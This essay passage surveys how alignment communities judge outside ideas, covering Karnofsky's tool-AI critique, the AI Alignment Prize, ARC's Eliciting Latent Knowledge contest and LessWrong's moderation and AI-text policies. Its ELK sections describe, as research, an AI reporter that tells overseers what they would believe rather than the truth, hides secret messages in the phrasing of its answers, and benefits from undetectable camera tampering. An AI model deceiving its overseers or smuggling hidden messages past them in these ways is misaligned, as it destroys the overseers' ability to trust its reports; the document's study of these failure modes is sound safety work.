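The most prominent outside criticism came in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. Among other objections, he thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the result and how it was reached. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could work this way, and that it would be much safer than an agent with supposedly Friendly goals.

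Yudkowsky replied in June. He argued that a driver can judge a route because the aim is simple and the route is easy to understand, but a plan from a superhuman AI might have more consequences than any user could examine. The AI would have to choose which ones to mention, and choosing well would require knowing what people care about, which was already the hard part of Friendly AI. He also disputed that tool AI was an obvious idea the institute had overlooked, since well-known AI researchers had not proposed it and several other critics, including Hibbard, had each thought a different solution was obvious.

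The reply identified a real weakness, since users cannot safely approve a plan they don't understand, but it did not show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. The user of a tool can decline to carry out such a plan, whereas an agent would already have started carrying it out.

Readers made Karnofsky's post one of the highest-scoring on the site, although it argued against funding the institute that Yudkowsky had founded. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of its management. LessWrong's readers could clearly tolerate a hostile argument, at least from someone with Karnofsky's reputation. An unknown critic might have had more trouble getting anyone to read even 1,000 words, and Karnofsky's post was many times that long.

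### The deleted post

Moderation on LessWrong went badly wrong in July 2010, when Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko and banned discussion of its subject. Roko had suggested that a future well-meaning AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't do enough to help create it. On this reasoning, only people who had read the argument would have anything to fear. Yudkowsky's defenders cited reports that the post had given readers nightmares, and some thought he was mainly protecting the community.

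In December a LessWrong user posted a protest titled *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Seven weeks earlier, the user had promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 percent each time the site censored something. With about 6.9 billion people alive, an increase of one in a million would mean roughly 6,900 expected deaths. After Yudkowsky deleted another post, the user claimed to have carried out the threat within 20 minutes and argued that a penalty announced in advance was a rule, not blackmail. Nobody could have verified such a small change in risk. As the title indicates, other readers' votes lowered the user's karma, the site's score for votes received, by 100 points.

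Deleting Roko's post was not a false rejection in the sense used here, because the post did not claim to solve Friendly AI. But the ban also stopped people who thought the argument was wrong from refuting it on the site where it had appeared. The ban lasted about five years, while the argument spread widely elsewhere, often without a good rebuttal. Unlike the gun ban of 1999, which ended after two weeks, it had no end date, and one person had imposed it.

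In December 2012 Yudkowsky posted a draft deletion policy that put his informal rules in writing. Readers would still do most of the moderating by voting. Administrators might delete spam, harassment, personal information, talk of violence against identifiable people, posts by prolific trolls and replies to them, dangerous information, and posts on subjects they had asked people to drop. The policy did not bind the administrators, who could delete other things or leave any of these up.

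Many readers thought this sensible, arguing that academic conferences also exclude people and that leaving a website is far easier than leaving a country. Another reader had run a mailing list for over a decade with hardly any moderation and no serious trouble. One asked administrators to send authors the text of deleted posts so they wouldn't lose their writing, though a moderator of a large forum elsewhere had found this too much work.

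Open comments also corrected a claim in the draft. As an example of dangerous information, the draft said that most of the 685 Japanese children who went to hospital after a 1997 *Pokémon* episode with flashing lights had seen the flashes on news reports. Readers found an account saying that 618 children had reached hospital by 7:30 that evening, before the news replayed the sequence, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

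### What a newcomer could not look up

Someone who brought a proposal to SL4 in 2003 had no list of the problems it needed to solve. The Busy Beaver group could show a newcomer exactly which machines were still open, but Friendly AI researchers were slow to write down anything similar. Twelve years after *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* that his next task was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI" as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first.

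The newcomer also had no list of proposals that had failed. SL4 archived its messages by date, and former readers remembered the mailing list as very repetitive. In 2011, when it was nearly inactive, one of them was still suggesting that somebody sort its best messages by subject. Hibbard kept links to both sides of his dispute on his university web page, which SL4 did not do. Without a common record, a ban on old arguments was hard to enforce fairly because newcomers could not easily find out which arguments were old. The organisers of a 2022 prize contest did better by publishing counterexamples that new proposals had to overcome.

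The same dispute therefore kept coming back. Yudkowsky restated his side in a 2008 post, *Magical Categories*, and stressed that Hibbard's proposal had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Hibbard called the piece, which ran in a computer graphics publication, a column. In 2015, nine years after he was banned from SL4, Loosemore took up Hibbard's case on LessWrong in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He asked again how an AI could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still mistake smiley faces for human happiness.

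Nobody tested even the parts of the argument about existing technology. Yudkowsky's draft chapter illustrated how training can teach the wrong rule with the story of a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Hibbard objected that his design would not use such a primitive network, and the two argued about this for several messages, but neither asked whether the experiment had taken place. The writer Gwern Branwen later traced the story through decades of retellings and concluded that the experiment probably never happened.

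## Prize contests for alignment proposals

From 2017, alignment researchers offered prizes for the kind of proposal that newcomers had once posted to SL4. The first contest had no clearer standard for success than SL4 did. In 2022 another group published in advance the objections that a winning entry had to overcome.

### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment published online by the end of that year. They ran the contest, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for it and made the final decisions. Entries could be any length and address any technical, philosophical or strategic question. The organizers described the judging only as subjective.

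The entries varied widely. One person proposed raising AIs in a simulated world, watching how they treated one another, and releasing only the best, "Someone on the level of Gandhi." In the second round, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize with a 67-page technical paper. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement of the second-round results objected to rewarding work that had begun before the contest. Another commenter replied that if only work caused by the prize could win, every winner would have to appear to have needed the prize.

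The prize ran for four rounds. The entry and winner counts below come from LessWrong's page on the *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January to April 1, 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April 15 to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| July 15 to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) more than doubled the entry period after the third round, in case two and a half months had been too short. The number of entries fell again, although the chance of winning had risen from 15 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the last.

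The organisers then ended the prize because participation kept falling, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev explained in *Announcement*. In the comments, Slepnev wrote that the prize offered too little money and prestige, and that its novelty had drawn people to the first two rounds. He thought ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries, and curl's later experience with bounties made that fear look reasonable. The main burden was time, and he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

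Another reason readers suggested was that the winning work looked so polished that beginners saw no point in competing with professionals. One commenter could not find any winner with a full-time occupation outside alignment. Alexander Turner, who had won money in each of the last two rounds, replied that he had developed his first winning idea in his spare time, at five to ten hours a week, while taking courses and researching molecular design. Slepnev concluded from the discussion that beginners needed "gradual rewards", which a competition for the best work could not provide.

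The announcements usually included a sentence or two of praise for each winner and did not explain why the other entries lost. Entrants who submitted early could get feedback, but the contest left no public record of which ideas had failed or why, so a newcomer in 2019 had little more to learn from than one in 2003.

Christiano also tried paying for criticism. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. The contest he helped run in 2022 paid for proposals again, but its organisers did the criticism themselves.

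### The AI that guards a diamond

By then Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that had two researchers when the contest opened. In December 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, described the problem ARC was working on. Latent knowledge is information that an AI model uses to make its predictions but does not state. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training the model to report that information honestly when asked.

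Their example is an AI that runs a vault with a diamond inside. The vault has a camera and many locks, traps and other devices, which can work together in ways too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

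The video can look good even when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might let a thief cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the screen. In that sense the AI "knows" about the theft, although nobody watching the video would.

ARC first proposed adding a second part, called the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, where they were sure of the answer, and hope that its answers would stay truthful in hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would pass that training. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and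 gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like those in the first two rows, because human labelers would get the third wrong. The two reporters therefore score equally well in training. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that says whatever people are most likely to believe and so answers "Yes" to that question.

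Yudkowsky had pointed out the same kind of ambiguity in Hibbard's design. ARC's version is easier to work on because it requires only a truthful answer about whether a diamond is in a room, not an AI that values human happiness.

### Builder and breaker

ARC's researchers look for a solution by playing a game with two roles, which one person can play alone:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter.
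2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the honest reporter after all.

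Whoever loses the argument has to try again, the builder with a new proposal or the breaker with a new story. To win, the breaker must show that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew better. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knew", and wrote that people would have to use their judgement until somebody found one. They did not think the lack of a definition mattered yet, because every proposal so far had failed in cases that nobody would dispute.

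The first proposal, training on easy cases, fails against the human simulator, a reporter that imitates a human observer. The builder's first repair is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the videos truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the video. The human simulator gives the same wrong answer, so training penalises it.

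The breaker answers with a better simulator, which imitates an observer who patiently checks for all 100 weaknesses. It therefore catches everything a human operator could try and scores as well as the honest reporter. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands, and a very capable AI might find one.

The builder's second repair is to teach people that physics. Other AI systems would run experiments and explain the results, and the operator would use this knowledge to stage attacks that the patient observer could not catch. The breaker objects that this could take too much computing power. ARC wanted a method that needed only slightly more computing power than training the AI without it, but training may pick up useful patterns with far less than other AI systems would need to discover and explain them. If both used the same amount, the vault's AI could still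 know things that the best-informed human did not, and a reporter that imitated this human would not report them.

Each counterexample in this exchange gave the builder a specific fault to repair, and each repair made it harder for the breaker to construct the next counterexample. ARC hoped the game would end with either a method that survived every attack on paper, which researchers could then start to test, or a single case that defeated every method anyone could think of.

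### A list of objections to beat

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role and propose solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample ARC had already listed, so that "the breaker would need to specify something new". A proposal could win even if ARC then found a new counterexample. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that was either especially promising or took a new idea to break. ARC was willing to reward progress short of a solution, as the Göttingen fund had done when it paid Wieferich in 1909.

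The list summarised the report and an earlier post, and linked to fuller explanations. A winning method had to work even if all of the following were true, or its author had to explain why they could not be:

- The AI's picture of the world is so unlike a human's that translating one into the other takes an enormous amount of computation.
- Working out what a person would believe takes much less, and the AI can sometimes do so before it has worked out the truth.
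- The AI can tamper with the camera and the controls so thoroughly that no later experiment would reveal it.
- Tampering that people cannot detect has nothing recognisable in common with tampering that they can.

ARC could add to the list of counterexamples during the contest. If several people sent similar ideas, it could post the idea and a counterexample in the comments, and later entries had to address that counterexample too. ARC had already given $11,000 to four people for earlier proposals and had put the counterexamples to those proposals on the list.

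ARC could use the list to reject a proposal by naming the item it failed on, and the author could check that item and then repair the proposal or dispute the rejection. Lipke's list of common errors came only after Fleck's reviews, but ARC published its list before receiving entries, so people could rule out their own bad ideas without taking up a reviewer's time.

Newcomers also had less to learn, because they only had to make the next move in a game that came with several worked examples. They did not have to know the history of alignment research or say what would make an AI safe in general. ARC encouraged people to ask questions in the comments, "no matter how 'dumb' they are". Anyone could also email a rough outline before writing a full proposal. ARC would try to triage these outlines with a short reply that told entrants where they stood and what to do next, such as that the idea qualified,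 that it needed to deal with a particular problem, or that it definitely did not qualify.

Some people still ruled themselves out. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience came up with two strategies after two hours of reading but hesitated to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time. ARC replied that it wanted to see them. No one knows how many others had the same doubt and never mentioned it.

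### Where ARC drew the line

*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a group of proposals that built on one another, along with the counterexample to each. ARC's distinction between a prize and an honourable mention is clearest in this group.

Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers varied more. They considered two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. A human simulator must give the same answers about both because it relies on the video, while a direct translator gives different answers.

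The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state to pick at random among the many stories that fit the video. This is much easier than finding out the truth, and ARC had already listed the underlying problem, so the best of these proposals earned only honourable mentions.

Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers. They would train a second AI to use those answers in some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and reward the reporter when the second AI did well. Random answers should not help the second AI much.

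But a reporter could hide a code in the wording of its answers. If there are two natural ways to phrase each answer, 100 answers can carry any of 2¹⁰⁰ secret messages without changing their meaning. When people were unsure of the truth, the reporter could also answer arbitrarily and use those answers as the code. ARC thought that such channels would nearly always exist, so this counterexample required no new assumption about the world. ARC also gave honourable mentions to proposals that this counterexample defeated.

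Entrants revised their proposals to leave the reporter no room for a code in its answers. They limited it to a small set of possible answers, such as yes and no, and checked that its answers to different questions were consistent, so it could no longer make up each answer separately.

To defeat this version, the breaker had to find facts that the reporter could invent without contradicting anything else. ARC's simplest example was events on the dark side of the Moon. The builder could forbid questions about the Moon, but a vault also has hidden places. Once tampering is possible, almost anything could be happening behind the false picture, and a reporter could send its message by choosing which of those stories to tell. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently, but could imagine cases in which it might. It counted this as a new and more pessimistic assumption, so the repaired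 proposals won prizes. Sixteen of the entrants or teams that ARC credited with prizeworthy proposals used some version of this idea.

Sam Marks instead proposed penalising sudden changes in the answers given about nearly identical events. Suppose a thief tries repeatedly to put up the fake screen, taking one second the first time and half as long on each attempt as on the one before. The tenth attempt takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames of the video. Hardly anything about the theft has changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answers about both, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe".

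ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the stored text but can reverse its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty would apply to it too.

### The results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the entries sent before January 14. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, including $20,000 to Marks. Most of the contest's entries arrived in the following month, before it closed on February 15.

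| Outcome | Proposals | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of $5,000 to $20,000 | 32 | $250,000 |
| Honourable mention of $1,000 | 24 | $24,000 |
| Neither | 141 | None |
| **Total** | **197** | **$274,000** |

About 16 percent of the proposals won a prize, close to the share of reports that curl confirmed in its better years. The comparison slightly favors the contest, since a proposal could win despite a known fault. But ARC offered far more money than curl did for a typical flaw, and said it was surprised by the number and quality of the submissions. The contest probably received fewer poor entries because entrants had to read a long technical report to understand the rules and, in early 2022, could not yet ask ChatGPT to write an entry.

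Many entrants had the same ideas, and ARC had already considered most of the approaches. It sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into a few groups, each with its own counterexample, so one explanation could show everyone in a group why their idea failed. ARC learned little from the contest. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to its researchers, but none earned the $50,000 prize.

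### Twenty to thirty hours

Holden Karnofsky's Effective Altruism Forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* encouraged people to enter. He warned that most entrants would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. He had almost no formal technical education and had never written machine-learning code or read a machine-learning textbook.

Karnofsky first spent 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about it on walks, and sending ARC a batch of rough ideas. At that point he did not expect to produce anything that would qualify for a prize. After another 10 to 15 hours he had proposals that ARC would have rewarded with $15,000 if he had not sat on its board.

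He was an outsider to the technical work, but he had often discussed AI safety with Christiano, had read a draft of the report, and had asked questions that led to clarifications in it. Someone without those advantages would probably have needed longer. An ARC employee suggested a benchmark of about 30 hours for a person with a degree in mathematics or computer science and no background in alignment, split evenly between reading, resolving confusions and working on a proposal. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped write the report, thought she would have had an even chance of winning $5,000 after 20 hours of work if she had started with the finished text.

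If a typical entry took 20 hours, entrants spent nearly 4,000 hours on the 197 proposals. ARC had already considered most of the ideas, but the entrants had chosen to do the work and learned about the problem in the process. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, spent hours on reports that some claimants had produced in minutes.

Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mainly to find people ARC might hire, and ARC said it wanted to support anyone who understood the problem well enough to start contributing. The contest may have worked well as a way to recruit researchers, even though it was full of repeated ideas. One participant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on ELK together, and the friend later joined Anthropic to do safety research. Nobody seems to have counted how many entrants took a similar path.

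### One judge

No entry solved ELK, and ARC alone decided which ones came close. ARC admitted in the rules that they were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion. Afterwards it acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not have time to correct. It added that failing to win was not a reliable sign that a proposal lacked value.

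It was sometimes hard to decide whether a counterexample was new. Some entrants proposed penalising reporters that used too many parts of the predictor. ARC's counterexample to this idea was technically different from one in its report but had the same structure. The entrants would win only if it counted as new. ARC called the question "a little bit ambiguous", but in most cases did not have to settle it because the proposals also contained other ideas. Another entrant wrote that their submission seemed hardly different from the sixteen that had used a second AI.

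ARC used neither a proof assistant, which would have given everyone the same answer, nor a second group of judges, which might at least have shown how often reasonable people disagreed. It did not publish all the entries, although entrants could post their own. Outsiders could examine ARC's reasons for rejecting a type of proposal much more easily than its decision on a particular entry.

### Why assume the worst?

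A more basic criticism is that ARC rejected proposals for failing in situations that may never arise. One early suggestion was to put extra cameras and other sensors in the vault, keep them out of the AI's training, and show their readings to the people who answered the questions. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, ARC replied that the AI might work out where the sensors were and predict what people would conclude from them. ARC added that tiny machines might fake the results of new experiments. For example, if someone broke an egg to see whether it was real, the machines could make a cracking sound and produce a yolk.

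A counterexample counted even if nobody believed it would happen. ARC claimed only that such failures were possible, and the builder had to show that they were not. ARC accepted that the suggestions it rejected might work in practice. It said that estimating how likely the failures were would be interesting, but that it was not trying to do that.

A method that would fail in one AI system out of a thousand is therefore rejected, just like one that would fail in all of them. The rejection correctly indicates that the method doesn't work in every case, but it is much less helpful to a company that has to choose between two imperfect safeguards and needs to know which is less likely to fail. Karnofsky, who admired ARC's approach, also thought it unclear how much the problem would matter in practice.

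Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for assuming the worst case. They feared that a method that worked on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problem, because a model that cannot fool people behaves the same way whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. A worst-case solution would keep working however capable the AI became.

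They also thought the strict standard made research faster, because a researcher can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to program and test one. Karnofsky found this argument persuasive because alignment theory has few natural ways to tell whether an idea is any good, so people can easily spend years on what he called "fake progress". Under ARC's rule, one clear failure is enough reason for a researcher to try something else. A counterexample can also show experimenters what to look for, even if it never happens.

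These reasons support using the worst case to decide what to study next more than they support treating it as a final verdict. The method also depends on the breaker being right. ARC was unsure whether its counterexample to one group of proposals that compressed the predictor's internal state would be computationally feasible. In the report, Christiano and colleagues called one of their own arguments against consistency checks "very far from watertight". A breaker in this game tells a plausible story about an AI that nobody has built, so they cannot prove the point by running a program, as Castryck and Decru did when they broke SIKE.

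### Students, then experts

In the AI Alignment Awards, an essay contest announced later in 2022, about ten undergraduate and graduate students were to grade every essay without knowing who had written it. Essays that scored at least 85 would go to about five senior researchers and directors of alignment organisations, who would also grade them blind and choose at least three winners for each of the two questions.

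This arrangement saved the experts' time. It also kept famous names from influencing the grades, which ARC had not tried to do. But the students, who were the least experienced judges, made the most rejections. An essay that scored 84 because its approach was unfamiliar would never reach anyone better able to recognise its value. A grade also helps an author less than a counterexample does, because the author can try to answer a counterexample but has to guess why an essay scored 84.

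### ARC's next problem

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more mathematical question that it described as central to its approach to ELK. It released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Busy Beaver contributors reason this way about Antihydra. ARC wanted precise rules for making such arguments and for revising them when someone points out a connection between the quantities.

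## Screening and review on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

ARC's contest ended after it had judged 197 proposals against a list of known counterexamples. LessWrong's moderators judge posts and comments from strangers every day, on almost any subject, without such a list.

### A newcomer's first post

A moderator reads every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, much as Yudkowsky proposed for the Extropians list in 2000. When newcomers start to write, LessWrong shows them a notice that describes the site as "somewhere in between a forum and a university or academic journal" and compares a first post to an application. According to the notice, the opening paragraphs should state the main point, hint at the strongest argument for it, and answer any well-known objections, and posts about AI have to meet a higher standard. Newcomers can start with three comments a day and one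 post a week, a limit that loosens as readers upvote their writing.

Readers vote on whatever the moderators approve, and some established users' votes count double. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) explains why the moderators don't rely on votes alone. A weak post wastes many readers' time and can still turn up in search results after they vote it down. But when moderators block a post, the decision depends on a few people who often disagree, and nobody else can see their mistakes. As a compromise, the moderators decided to block weak submissions but publish them on a separate page, usually with the reason for the rejection.

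The moderators choose from a set of standard reasons, each of which sends the author a short explanation:

- introductory or low-quality writing about AI;
- no reference to earlier discussion of the subject;
- missing basics of reasoning, such as defining terms and expressing uncertainty;
- an introduction that does not make the purpose clear;
- muddled reasoning, such as conclusions that do not follow from the premises;
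- a post copied from another blog and written for different readers;
- gratuitous offensiveness.

Most of these concern novelty, relevance or presentation, and only muddled reasoning is mainly about whether the argument works. Fleck told an author which equation was wrong, and ARC told entrants which counterexample defeated their idea, but someone whose post is called "low quality" has to guess what to fix. The moderators often add a more specific note, which helps but takes longer to write.

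LessWrong's moderators rejected one post because it did not meet the standard for writing about AI and because they could not rule out that a language model had written it. In the rejection notice, they recommended trying again with something short that concentrates on the strongest argument, and admitted that they don't have time to review every AI essay thoroughly. An author who did not use a language model can write to the moderators and try to convince them that he or she is a real person, but they still may not publish the post.

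Anyone who disagrees with a decision can message the moderators, raise it in a monthly discussion thread, or write a post about moderation in general. Outsiders can also search the page of rejected submissions for good work that the moderators missed. One reader who tried this soon found an article in Chinese, a video message addressed to Yudkowsky, and a post by someone who heard voices at night, and came away with more respect for the moderators. But these submissions were easy to judge. A mistaken rejection would more likely be a long, awkwardly written argument that takes an hour to follow, and few people have a reason to spend that long on a stranger's rejected post.

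The comparison to an application may also discourage people who would write good posts. One reader said it would have made them spend too long revising a first post, or abandon several ideas. Another replied that an orchestra doesn't apologise for holding auditions. A moderator worried that the people who read such notices most carefully might also be the most likely to write good posts. After a week, the notice had not obviously reduced submissions, but this is only slightly reassuring because the total could stay the same while careful writers dropped out. The engineer who nearly didn't share two ideas with ARC had a similar doubt.

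### How much the moderators reject

The moderators publish the submissions they reject but do not seem to publish totals. The available figures come from their remarks in discussions and from one user's count of published posts.

| When | What | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | New users' comments rejected | About 9 a day |
| April 2023 | New users' comments that met the standard | 2 or 3 a day |
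| April 2023 | New posts rejected | A few a day |
| Spring 2025 | Posts submitted that a language model had written | 4 or 5 a day |
| February 2026 | Posts published by all users | 507 in the month |

In 2023, between 18 and 25 percent of newcomers' comments passed screening, slightly more than the share of proposals that won an ELK prize. The comparison is loose because a comment only has to be worth reading to pass.

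In another discussion, a moderator estimated that about a dozen obviously AI-written posts arrived each day and that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes in total. That is 25 to 75 seconds per post, much less than the six-minute screen in the worked example at the start. In that time a moderator can recognise a style of writing but cannot follow an unfamiliar argument. A moderator told LessWrong readers in 2025 that with only a few minutes for each new user, "it's very helpful to be able to rely on style cues." The moderator expected those cues to stop working within months, because language models were getting better at avoiding their usual phrases.

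### Membership of the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum adds another filter for technical work. It opened in 2018, and in its first three years several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, the Forum shares a database with LessWrong, everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, and Forum members can promote any LessWrong post or comment to the Forum, which keeps its own karma scores.

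Nonmembers can also submit work to the AI Alignment Forum. The Forum promises them a decision within three days in its confirmation message, *AF Non Member Submission Success*. Meanwhile, the submission is already on LessWrong, where anyone can read it and comment. If the Forum rejects it, the author loses some expert readers, but the work stays public.

Becoming a member has been harder to understand. In a comment on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who studied the inner workings of AI models described applying through the website twice in 2020, giving more detail about this research the second time, and hearing nothing either time. A co-author who was already a member then asked a moderator he knew, who suggested posting on LessWrong and having the post promoted. They used the co-author's account instead, and the student could not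 reply to comments on their joint post. The moderators treated the form as a way to collect information and did not answer applications.

A moderator outlined the standard for membership in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*. Nobody had been actively adding members or promoting posts for some time. The moderator now planned to read a candidate's comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it hard to say what made a comment helpful. This test judges candidates by their work rather than their degrees, but they cannot tell how close they are to passing. By contrast, a stranger who settled a Busy Beaver machine did not need to join anything, because others could check the proof.

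### Text written by AI

In March 2025 LessWrong adopted a written policy on AI-generated text. Newcomers could not use any. Established users could have help from a language model if they added significant value, checked and understood every statement, and vouched for the result. As a rough guide, LessWrong suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. As an exception, an AI agent could post without a human co-author if it had little-known information that it believed would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future.

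The moderators made no exceptions for people with disabilities or people writing in a second language. They said that a good reason for using a language model did not improve the text, and that they could not investigate who had one. A non-native speaker with a high score on an English test objected that the rule might block good ideas from other cultures. This commenter said that their ideas were entirely their own, but that checking grammar and technical terms with a language model could make their writing look like AI output. A moderator replied that, at worst, such writers were back where they had been before language models existed. Another non-native speaker did not share the objection and suggested accepting a few grammatical errors or asking a person to read the draft.

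In 2026 the moderators replaced the policy, partly because they had, in their words, applied it "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Text that a language model has written or heavily rewritten must now go in a block labelled with the model's name. Authors may still use AI to do research, criticize drafts and make light corrections. Software scores the rest of each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold, including those by established authors. People who don't write English can write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word. A newcomer's first post will probably still be rejected if most of it is in a labelled block.

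The moderators' main argument is that readers treat a post as testimony. When an author writes that a result was surprising, or that a claim is very likely true, readers learn something about what the author has seen and thinks. They can ask why, and the author should be able to answer. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may have to admit that they aren't that confident. Stenberg had a similar reason for asking people to write the first paragraph of a curl report themselves.

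Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that labels would make readers dismiss good posts. He often dictates a full draft, has a model tidy it in his style, and then edits the result. The moderators answered that transcription with light editing was fine and that none of the posts he mentioned would have triggered the detector. Some users thought the rule was looser for well-known authors. The moderators had said that they would judge light editing partly by knowing it when they saw it, which is an easier standard to meet for authors whose work they already know.

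Another writer at first defended the same method. He was two-thirds of the way through a long series and had noticed nothing wrong with the tidied transcripts. He later said he had found them "basically useless" and was rewriting almost every sentence. He blamed his dictation more than the model, because he had explained the ideas well enough for himself but not for other readers. His change of mind supports the moderators' view that authors are poor judges of how well such a text expresses what they mean.

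The EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, has taken a milder approach. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026 the EA Forum (2026) has labelled posts automatically according to a detector's score. Labelling does less harm than rejection when the detector is wrong, because a mislabelled post loses only some of its readers, while a rejected one loses nearly all of them. But labelling also leaves readers with more bad posts to skip.

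A LessWrong user raised a different objection to the 2026 policy while the moderators were preparing it. The user argued that someone who did good alignment research with AI would also have to persuade people to read text in a block they associated with rubbish. A moderator replied that models could not yet do useful alignment research largely by themselves, and that the leading AI companies would probably be the first to achieve this. That answer may soon be outdated, given what AI did in mathematics the same year. The Busy Beaver group accepted AI-written proofs because Rocq could check them. LessWrong has no equivalent checker for prose arguments, so its software treats a sound argument in a chatbot's style the same way as an empty one.

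### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Many people who make these submissions sincerely believe that they have solved something. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a LessWrong post written for them, points out that far more people have wrongly believed they made a breakthrough with a language model than have made one, and that most new scientific ideas are wrong anyway. It therefore asks readers to test their idea against reality even if they feel certain about it, and to be as sceptical of it as they would be of somebody else's.

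A commenter on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* added two tests that a claimant can apply without a reviewer:

- Does the claimant know the state of the art? It isn't necessary to have read every important paper, but the claimant should be able to find one, follow its references, and soon understand it as a professional would.
- Has the claimant done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists? The commenter thought that most of these breakthroughs were guesses without numbers, so most of that work still lay ahead.

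These tests move work from the reviewer to the claimant, as Stenberg's requirements for curl reports do. They are fair to outsiders in one respect, since nobody needs a university post to follow references or make a prediction. But someone who doesn't know what it feels like to understand a paper at a professional level cannot apply them accurately, and a chatbot that praised the idea will probably praise the claimant's knowledge too.

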